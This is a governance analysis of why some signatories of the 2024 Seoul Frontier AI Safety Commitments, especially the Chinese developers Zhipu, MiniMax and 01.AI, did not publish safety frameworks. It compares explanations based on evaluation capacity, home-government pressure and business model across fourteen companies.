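| Severe risks | The main subject | Research on "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots | Assessment of misuse in frontier fields and high-risk scenarios |

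A company could therefore keep all its Chinese commitments without telling anyone when it would hold back a model. The two sets of promises don't conflict, though, because publishing a full safety framework would also meet the Chinese commitment on disclosure.

The Chinese promises did have some follow-up. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, states that 18 companies disclosed 43 safety practices in July 2025. These included safety teams, risk baselines and red-teaming methods. CAICT doesn't name the companies, so it is unclear whether any of the three Seoul signatories took part.

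It is also unclear whether companies have accepted the newer promise on frontier misuse. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, noted that DeepSeek was missing from the second round. A reader replied that the July text was a plan for future work and that companies had not yet signed it.

### Did Beijing discourage frameworks?

Singer suggests, plausibly, that the Chinese government could have seen red lines as too restrictive because it wanted AI to boost the economy and was worried about the lasting effects of its earlier crackdown on technology companies. That would explain why the domestic commitments contain no thresholds, but it doesn't show that officials objected when a company wanted to set its own.

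The best evidence that the Chinese government didn't actively discourage safety frameworks comes from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025, it published a framework for managing frontier risks with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The framework sets "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" that give early warning. The laboratory also tested Chinese and foreign models for these risks, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the results in February 2026. A state laboratory has no investors or customers to worry about, so this doesn't prove that a company would have felt equally free to publish. But officials who disliked such documents would be unlikely to have let the laboratory publish one during China's main AI conference.

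In its 2026 report, CAICT even advises companies to decide how much frontier risk they will accept, and gives OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as an example. CAICT runs the domestic commitments, so its advice is hard to reconcile with an official policy against frameworks.

Yet in the same report, CAICT describes the Seoul commitments as a promise to complete specified tests before release, and doesn't mention the promise to publish a framework. An official who relied on that description would have had no reason to ask Zhipu for one.

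The government did require companies to register public chatbots and image generators, under rules from July 2023. *AI Safety in China*, a review of 2024, counts 238 systems registered that year and 302 in total, and compares the process to licensing. The tests cover content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. A company that fails them can lose access to the Chinese market, but it loses nothing at home by not having a safety framework. It would make sense for companies to assign their available safety staff to the registration tests first.

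The expert panel that graded companies for the Future of Life Institute saw this kind of deference in Zhipu. The institute attributes Zhipu's rating largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the company's own safety leadership, and calls relying entirely on government guidance "complete passivity" in the face of highly advanced AI.

Official interest in severe risks has grown since the Paris deadline. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a September 2025 document from China's most influential AI standards body that shows increasing concern about misuse of open-source models and loss of control. The document recommends strict control and traceability so that nobody can use advanced AI to develop weapons of mass killing, but it is only guidance, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

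The government has also been preparing more detailed standards. CAICT reports that the industry ministry's AI standards committee published a plan for safety standards in July 2025, and that CAICT itself is leading work on a standard for how companies manage AI risks.

Making such standards compulsory would test the home-state explanation better than anything so far, because the government's demands would change while the companies stayed the same. But the standards might not require public documents. According to Singer, earlier recommendations and a voluntary pledge from the alliance became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If that happens again, the law could require risk baselines and reports to regulators, and the three companies could comply without ever keeping their Seoul promise.

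### What Zhipu's survey answers reveal

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to answer the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey. It reported a Safety Center with more than ten technical staff, whose work on the immediate safety of its products includes preventing jailbreaks and building filters. In the previous year, it had tested its ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours and run a live emergency drill. It also had round-the-clock contacts with government agencies for particular risks.

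A team of that size could write a safety framework, since Magic wrote one with 23 employees in the whole company. From July 2025, Zhipu could also have adapted the Shanghai laboratory's framework.

Zhipu may already have part of a framework internally. It answered that it has a written policy of notifying a regulator when tests show that a model exceeds its "unacceptable-risk" threshold, which the survey defines as a level of risk that bars deployment under the company's own safety framework. Zhipu also answered that it had published no framework, so it may keep its threshold private, or it may have read the question loosely and had illegal content in mind. OpenAI, which publishes its thresholds, answered that it had no written policy of notifying anyone. Zhipu seems to be accountable mainly to officials, while OpenAI explains more to the public.

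Zhipu came closest to explaining its silence when the institute asked whether it had a plan for keeping artificial general intelligence under control. It replied that it had an internal plan but had not published it because the field was developing rapidly and the solutions were still uncertain. The same reason could explain why it has not published a safety framework. But every developer faces this uncertainty, and those that published frameworks have revised them as they learned more.

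The capacity explanation fits dangerous-capability evaluations better. The institute's panel gave Zhipu an F for risk assessment. One survey question was about training a model to excel at a dangerous task before release, to find out how much harm it could do if misused. Zhipu had done this only for deceptive or autonomous behaviour, not for biology, chemistry or cyberattacks. OpenAI had not done it at all for GPT-5.5, but it doesn't release that model's weights, whereas anyone can download Zhipu's models and train them this way.

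The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has since tested one of those models, GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. Zhipu had reported no results of its own on cyber capabilities or safeguards.

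Zhipu might therefore lack the specialists to set thresholds for biological weapons. More broadly, CAICT reports that methods for identifying and testing AI risks are seriously inadequate and that developers struggle to put abstract principles into practice. These problems could explain a vague framework, or one that left the difficult tests for later, as Magic's did, but they are a much weaker explanation for why Zhipu published nothing in two years. There is too little public information about safety staff at MiniMax and 01.AI to judge whether they lack specialists too.

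### Three different businesses

Zhipu can't easily argue that frontier thresholds are irrelevant to it. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. Its overall capabilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Magic was much further behind the leaders than Zhipu when it published its policy.

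Zhipu lost 4.72 billion yuan in 2025, according to CnTechPost's *Zhipu open-sources flagship GLM-5.1 model and raises prices* (2026). That is about $690 million, more than six times its revenue of $105 million. Losses that large give it a strong reason to avoid a safety framework, or any other rule, that might delay a release. Like Mistral, Zhipu also uses open weights to attract customers. But more than 242,000 developers were paying for its coding service, so it could still earn money from a model that was too dangerous to release with open weights.

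Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and MiniMax followed a day later. By mid-July, investors valued Zhipu at $65 billion, up from $7 billion at the listing, so it could afford to hire a few evaluators. It was also planning a second listing in Shanghai.

To list, both companies had to publish a prospectus describing the material risks to their business. Investors need to know about losses, lawsuits and sanctions, but the listing rules don't require a developer to state when a model would be too dangerous to release. The prospectuses show that both companies could produce long, carefully checked documents about risk when they had to. A listing may make lawyers more cautious, because shareholders could complain if a company broke a public promise. Such caution can't explain the missed deadline, which passed eleven months before either company listed.

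According to the consultancy Gartner (2026), the filings show that MiniMax builds its business around applications, while Zhipu puts infrastructure first. MiniMax can filter or withdraw applications it runs itself, so a promise to hold back a dangerous model should threaten its sales less than Zhipu's. Yet MiniMax still had no framework at the last count. The conflict between frameworks and open weights therefore explains MiniMax's lack of a framework less well than Zhipu's.

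01.AI fits the irrelevance version best. In January 2025, Chinese media reported that it was giving up training very large models and that part of the team responsible was moving to Alibaba. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, turned the company towards smaller models and business applications, and by March it was selling software built on DeepSeek's models. A company in this position has few frontier risks of its own to manage. But like Inflection AI, it signed the Seoul commitments after its retreat had begun, so it must have known its business was changing.

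### Did US sanctions give Zhipu a reason to stop?

On 15 January 2025, the US Department of Commerce accused Zhipu and several of its subsidiaries of helping to modernise China's military and added them to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed companies. Zhipu rejected the accusation, and according to the Future of Life Institute it still denies having military ties.

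The sanctions may have removed one reason to publish a framework. G42 could hope that publishing one would help it get American chips, but Zhipu had little prospect of that after 15 January. Zhipu may also have feared that American officials would treat any account of its models' dangerous capabilities as further evidence against it, though there is no sign that it did.

The sanctions probably came too late to have caused Zhipu to miss the deadline. By 15 January, 239 of the 265 days between the Seoul signing and the Paris summit had passed. A company that meant to publish on time should have had a draft by then, and nobody has reported that Zhipu abandoned one. Zhipu had also made its promise to Britain and South Korea, and the American export rules did not stop it from publishing a document.

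MiniMax and 01.AI are a useful comparison because the department did not list them that day. They signed the Seoul commitments three weeks later, so the treatment of Zhipu evidently hadn't persuaded them that promises to Western governments were pointless. But like Zhipu, they published no safety framework afterward. Zhipu itself was still willing to explain its safety work to a Western audience in 2026, when it answered a long survey that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral ignored.

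Sanctions could have made expert help harder for Zhipu to get. When the United States added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to its Entity List in March 2025, Elmgren and colleagues expected this to discourage exchanges with the academy, even though the list doesn't forbid non-commercial contact. An American evaluator might likewise have hesitated to advise Zhipu, but Zhipu could have turned to the Shanghai laboratory or Concordia AI instead. The sanctions may partly explain why Zhipu still has no framework, but it would probably have missed the deadline even without them.

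### What three companies under one government can show

Zhipu trains models close to the frontier, MiniMax concentrates on applications and 01.AI has largely stopped competing. None of the three had a published safety framework in June 2026, and because they differ so much, a shared cause is more plausible. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed the promise in Seoul, had none either, which supports the same conclusion. Alibaba is far too wealthy for a shortage of money to be the reason. Signing seems to have made no difference to whether a Chinese developer published a framework.

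But these companies share other conditions besides their government. They compete in the same market, where no major rival has published a framework and customers may never have asked for one. American chip export controls affect them all. Most of the campaigners and journalists who criticise companies for breaking the Seoul promise work in English and have little influence on Chinese customers. Without a Chinese developer that did publish, there is no way to separate the government's influence from these other conditions.

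The three cases are also weaker evidence for a specifically Chinese explanation than they seem. Eight of the twenty signatories have no severe-risk framework, and a random selection of eight would include all three Chinese companies about one time in 20. But six of those eight are among the nine signatories from outside the United States, and a random selection of six from those nine would include all three Chinese companies about one time in four. The fact to explain may be that American companies published, rather than that Chinese ones didn't.

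Even these odds hold only if each company decided independently. MiniMax and 01.AI signed when Zhipu was about to miss its deadline, and they could soon see that it suffered no consequences at home. If they followed Zhipu's example, the three companies are closer to one case than to three separate ones.

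## The cases side by side, and explanations outside the three

Fourteen of the twenty signatories help distinguish the three explanations. Eight have no framework for severe risks. Six published one but resemble the eight in country, size or product. The remaining six signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) are wealthy American companies close to the frontier, so a shortage of capacity, an uninterested government or a business model unrelated to severe risks would not have kept any of them from publishing.

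### Coding the fourteen cases

The codes describe each developer around February 2025, or when it published if that was earlier.

- Capacity is "enough" if the developer had staff who tested its models for safety or could clearly afford to hire some, and "short" if neither was true.
- Home-state pressure is "some" if the government had asked its own developers for public promises about severe AI risks, and "none" if it hadn't. The United States qualifies through the White House commitments of 2023, and South Korea through co-hosting the Seoul signing.
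- Distance from the frontier is "close" if the developer presented its general-purpose models as rivals to the leading ones. It is "distant" if its models were much smaller or more specialised, or if the developer thought frontier thresholds didn't suit its products.
- The outcome follows the list that METR kept in December 2025.

Each explanation has its own column and predicts that a developer will publish if the code in that column is "enough", "some" or "close". A cell supports the explanation if the prediction matches the outcome and counts against it if not. A cell counts neither way if there is too little public information to choose a code.

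| Developer | Evaluation capacity | Home-state pressure | Distance from the frontier | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | Enough: supports | Some: supports | Distant: undercuts | Published |
| Cohere | Enough: supports | Unclear: silent | Distant: undercuts | Published |
| xAI | Enough: supports | Some: supports | Close: supports | Published late |
| Naver | Enough: supports | Some: supports | Close: supports | Published |
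| G42 | Enough: supports | None: undercuts | Distant: undercuts | Published |
| Nvidia | Enough: supports | Some: supports | Distant: undercuts | Published |
| Mistral | Enough: undercuts | None: supports | Close: undercuts | No framework |
| Samsung | Enough: undercuts | Some: undercuts | Distant: supports | Substitute |
| IBM | Enough: undercuts | Some: undercuts | Distant: supports | Substitute |
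| TII | Enough: undercuts | None: supports | Distant: supports | No framework |
| Inflection AI | Short: supports | Some: undercuts | Close: undercuts | No framework |
| Zhipu | Enough: undercuts | None: supports | Close: undercuts | No framework |
| MiniMax | Unclear: silent | None: supports | Unclear: silent | No framework |
| 01.AI | Unclear: silent | None: supports | Distant: supports | No framework |

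The outcome column records only whether a developer published a framework, which is a poor measure of how safely the developer works. In the 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute, Zhipu scored 0.88 out of 4.3 without a framework, higher than xAI, which had one and scored 0.65.

### How many cases each explanation gets right

The count below assumes that either obstacle in a pair of explanations is enough to prevent publication, so a pair predicts a framework only if both codes are favourable. Crediting a pair whenever one of its members was right would be too generous.

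| Explanation | Publishers right (of 6) | Non-publishers right (of 8) | Total right | Wrong | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 6 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Home state | 4 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Business model | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Capacity and home state | 4 | 6 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Capacity and business model | 2 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Home state and business model | 2 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 0 |

These totals are unimpressive. Guessing that none of the fourteen companies had published would be right eight times. Only the home-state explanation, taken alone, beats that guess, and only by one case. The five non-publishers it predicts correctly include the three Chinese companies, which may have followed one another.

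Evaluation capacity works well as an explanation only for the companies that published. Of the eight that didn't, it explains only Inflection AI. Combining all three explanations gets ten cases right, the same number as combining capacity and home-government pressure. Adding the business model correctly predicts that Samsung and IBM would not publish, but wrongly predicts the same for Magic and Nvidia.

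Every row has at least one supporting cell, so at least one of the three factors can plausibly explain each company's behavior in hindsight. But three coin tosses per company would also produce at least one correct guess seven times in eight, or for about twelve of the fourteen companies.

### What changes under different codes

Four codes are open to dispute. Samsung and IBM each published a document, Inflection had arguably left the frontier by the deadline, and Mistral may have given the EU a framework that the public can't see. The next table shows how many cases each explanation predicts correctly if one of these codes changes, and if all four do. The last column shows how many cases would be right under the better of two blind guesses, that everyone published or that nobody did.

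| Coding | Capacity | Home state | Business | Capacity + state | Capacity + business | State + business | Blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | 9 | 6 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Samsung published | 8 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| IBM published | 8 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Inflection distant from the frontier | 7 | 9 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Mistral has a framework | 8 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
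| All four changes | 10 | 10 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 7 | 9 |

If Mistral has an unpublished framework, home-government pressure no longer explains the cases better than evaluation capacity does. Recoding Mistral on that basis would be a little unfair to the home-government explanation, though, because Mistral would probably have written the framework for European regulators well after the Paris deadline. The framework would therefore be weak evidence of the situation in February 2025.

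The business-model explanation's score depends heavily on whether Samsung and IBM count as publishers. If both do, it gets only four cases right. It never beats the blind guess in the table, even when Inflection's code changes in its favour. If the explanation also covers developers whose sales of open-weight models would suffer from a framework, it gets Mistral and Zhipu right too. That raises its original total to eight, which only equals the blind guess.

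Capacity and home state together come first or tie for first under every coding in the table. This result is less secure than it looks because the rule for home-state pressure counts requests for general promises about severe risk, which are a mild form of pressure. No home government is publicly known to have pressed a company to publish its Seoul framework, so a stricter rule that counted only that kind of pressure would code every developer as "none". The home-state explanation, alone or with capacity, would then predict that nobody published and would get eight cases right, the same number as the blind guess.

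xAI faced none of the three obstacles, so its delay needs some other explanation. If xAI is counted as a failure because it was late, each of the three explanations would fit one fewer case.

### What leaders believe about severe risk

Whether a company publishes a framework may depend on whether its leaders think the dangers are real. Magic and Mistral fit this explanation best. Magic compared advanced AI to nuclear technology and wrote a policy while its models were far from the frontier, contrary to what the business-model explanation predicts. Mistral had the money to develop a framework but had not published one, and the Future of Life Institute found that its leaders consistently play down frontier risk and sometimes dismiss it.

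Zhipu is the main problem for this account. In its December 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute named Zhipu alongside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies whose leaders had become more explicit about existential risks, but said this talk had not yet produced quantitative safety plans. Cohere is a counterexample in the other direction, because it doubted the research on catastrophic risks but still published a framework.

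Beliefs are also hard to measure separately from a company's interests. Arthur Mensch dismissed the American safety debate in the interview that Constantin reported, but that was nineteen months after Mistral missed its deadline, when he had a missing framework to defend as well as a product to sell. Statements from before May 2024 would be better evidence, particularly from companies that later changed leaders but kept the same business.

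### Outside evaluators and the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry nonprofit whose six members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, share information and guidance on frontier safety. All six signed in Seoul and published their frameworks on time. Of the other fourteen signatories, six published frameworks, one of them late.

Membership in the Frontier Model Forum partly selects for companies that would publish anyway. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, a firm must publicly disclose guidelines for evaluating and mitigating the risks of frontier models and show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. A company that qualifies has already done much of the work of producing a safety framework.

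The dates are consistent with some effect of membership in the Frontier Model Forum. Microsoft helped to found the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul signing. All three had been members for at least eight months when they published their first frameworks in February 2025. Other members included the three companies whose frameworks served as models for the commitments. But the Forum didn't introduce its series of technical reports on frameworks until April 2025, too late to help anyone meet the deadline.

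None of the fourteen companies in the case table belongs to the Forum, so membership can't explain why Magic published and Inflection didn't. Ties to outside evaluators might explain the difference, and they explain G42 better than either its home government or its distance from the frontier does. Campos (2025) says in *The EU Code of Practice* that SaferAI, which Campos founded, co-wrote G42's framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) names G42 and Anthropic as the two companies that had committed to having outsiders check whether they follow their own frameworks.

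TII, G42's neighbour, has no publicly known tie of this kind. But a company that has decided to write a framework will naturally look for help, so the tie could be a result of the decision. It would be useful to know which non-publishers METR or SaferAI approached and how those companies replied.

### Who kept their promises to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* provides the best evidence on voluntary AI promises beyond Seoul. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored the 16 companies that made eight commitments to the American government in 2023 and 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the four researchers independently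 scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled disagreements.

The average score was 53 percent. The groups differed considerably:

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum members | 6 | 74.4% |
| Everyone else | 10 | 40.7% |
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |

Apple, the remaining company, signed in July 2024.

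The early signatories' higher scores come almost entirely from the Forum members among them. The July group consisted of the six Forum members and Inflection, which scored only 37 percent, below the September average. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing business practices already fitted the commitments better. Downs and colleagues similarly argue that promises are easiest to keep when they require little change.

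Ten of the 16 companies also signed in Seoul. The eight of those that published a framework averaged 67.5 percent on the White House promises, compared with 45 percent for IBM and Inflection, which didn't. This looks like evidence that some companies are simply better at keeping promises. But six of the eight publishers belong to the Forum, and the pattern nearly disappears among the four companies that don't:

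| Company | White House score | Seoul framework |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 53% | Substitute |
| Nvidia | 50% | Published |
| Cohere | 43% | Published |
| Inflection AI | 37% | None |

IBM scored higher than both publishers, so outside the Forum a company's White House score does little to predict whether it published. The comparison is partly circular even for Forum members, because the researchers counted safety frameworks as evidence and three members had published theirs by the end of 2024.

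The individual indicators are more informative about motives. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since reporting capabilities helps sell the models. Only five reported safety evaluations, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed for every kind of risk on the government's list. This supports the broad idea behind the business-model explanation, that companies more readily keep promises that help sales, even though a company's distance from the frontier is a poor predictor of whether it published a safety framework.

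The study also provides a small test of the irrelevance argument. The July 2023 commitments covered models more powerful than any on the market. For the September group, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best model. The commitments could therefore apply to a developer's new models even if it was behind the frontier, yet the September group still scored much lower than the July group. The groups differed in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence against irrelevance as the main cause.

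Like the count of Seoul frameworks, these scores measure what companies disclosed. Most of the White House commitments didn't require public evidence, so a company could have kept a promise and still scored zero. A company could also have earned a point for a promise it wasn't keeping. Inflection earned one of only two points awarded for empowering a safety team, in terms that match its 2023 policy, but nearly all its staff had left by the cutoff date.

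### A vague promise

Wang and colleagues also found the White House commitments hard to interpret. Their two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, nearly one in four, partly because the wording was ambiguous. If researchers with a detailed rubric disagree that often, two companies could sincerely read the same promise differently.

Vagueness explains IBM and Samsung better than evaluation capacity or home-government pressure does. Both companies had money and a home government that had shown an interest in AI safety, yet each published a document that fell short of the Seoul terms.

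Samsung may also have confused the commitments with the broader Seoul AI Business Pledge. The Korea Times (2024) listed 14 companies that made that pledge. Eight of them, including Samsung and IBM, also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The other six of those eight, among them Naver and Cohere, each produced a framework that METR accepted. Making two similar promises was therefore not enough to cause confusion, though it might have made confusion more likely.

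The vagueness of the commitments is a poor excuse for the six companies that published nothing. Under the full text, reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, signatories may change their approach as the science develops, but they must explain the changes and the reasons for them in public updates. A company that decided against a framework could have used this provision, but none of the six is known to have done so.

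### No penalty for breaking it

No signatory faced a penalty for missing the deadline, so the lack of one can't by itself explain why some published and others didn't. But it can explain why a company may have missed the deadline over something as small as a busy manager or an unassigned task. The companies' reasons would then vary and often be trivial, which would produce a table much like the one above, where no column predicts the outcome well.

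This explains xAI's case better than any of the three factors does, because the company missed its own deadline, which carried no penalty, but met the one set by California's law. It also explains MiniMax and 01.AI, if they followed Zhipu's example.

Companies that published frameworks have also been retreating from their promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute's reviewers think Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near danger thresholds. Some now make a pause conditional on what their competitors do. All four have evaluators and are near the frontier, so limited capacity and irrelevance are poor explanations for the retreat. Competition is a better explanation, and little counteracted it because there was no penalty for retreating.

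The absence of a penalty cannot explain why twelve companies published at all. Willingness to accept legal duties also does not match which companies kept their Seoul promises. Meta kept its unenforceable promise to publish but declined to sign the EU's Code, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. IBM and Mistral signed the Code but did not keep their promise to publish, though signing may have placed very little burden on IBM.

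### Why binding law is a cleaner test

All the original signatories made the Seoul promise on the same day, and none faced a penalty for breaking it, so they can't be compared with similar companies that did. A law with a size threshold allows that comparison. A company just above California's compute and revenue thresholds and one just below may have similar staff, products and home governments, but only the larger one must publish a framework.

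A known starting date helps separate the law's effect from general trends. Suppose, for illustration, that eight developers had no framework when the law began, four just above its threshold and four just below. Within a year, three of the four above it and one of the four below publish frameworks. Easier access to examples and advice should affect both groups, so the smaller companies' publication rate is roughly what the larger companies' rate would have been without the law. The estimated effect is therefore 75 − 25 = 50 percentage points.

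A large jump at the threshold would mean that the larger companies had been able to publish all along but had lacked a reason to. If they were short of evaluators, the law should instead produce late frameworks, thin ones or fines, because a legal duty doesn't give companies more qualified staff, such as biologists. Developers whose sales are threatened by a framework might keep their models just below the threshold. If companies disclosed their compute, there would then be an unusual cluster of models slightly under 10^26 operations.

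European law also covers foreign developers, so the threat of a penalty can change while a developer's home government stays the same. The law sets a later deadline for models released before August 2025, so companies with only older models provide a comparison group for those with newer ones.

The real laws are less clear-cut than this. Very few companies are near California's thresholds for compute and revenue, and probably none of the eight non-publishers had clearly passed both by the time the law took effect. Companies also respond to laws they expect, so some of the effect comes before the law does, as apparently happened with xAI.

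In Europe, it isn't certain which companies the heaviest duties cover. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that these duties would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. They also warned that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years, and asked the Commission to narrow the scope. A developer above the threshold might therefore reasonably expect an exemption, which makes it harder to compare companies above and below it. Outsiders also can't see which companies have complied if the frameworks stay confidential.
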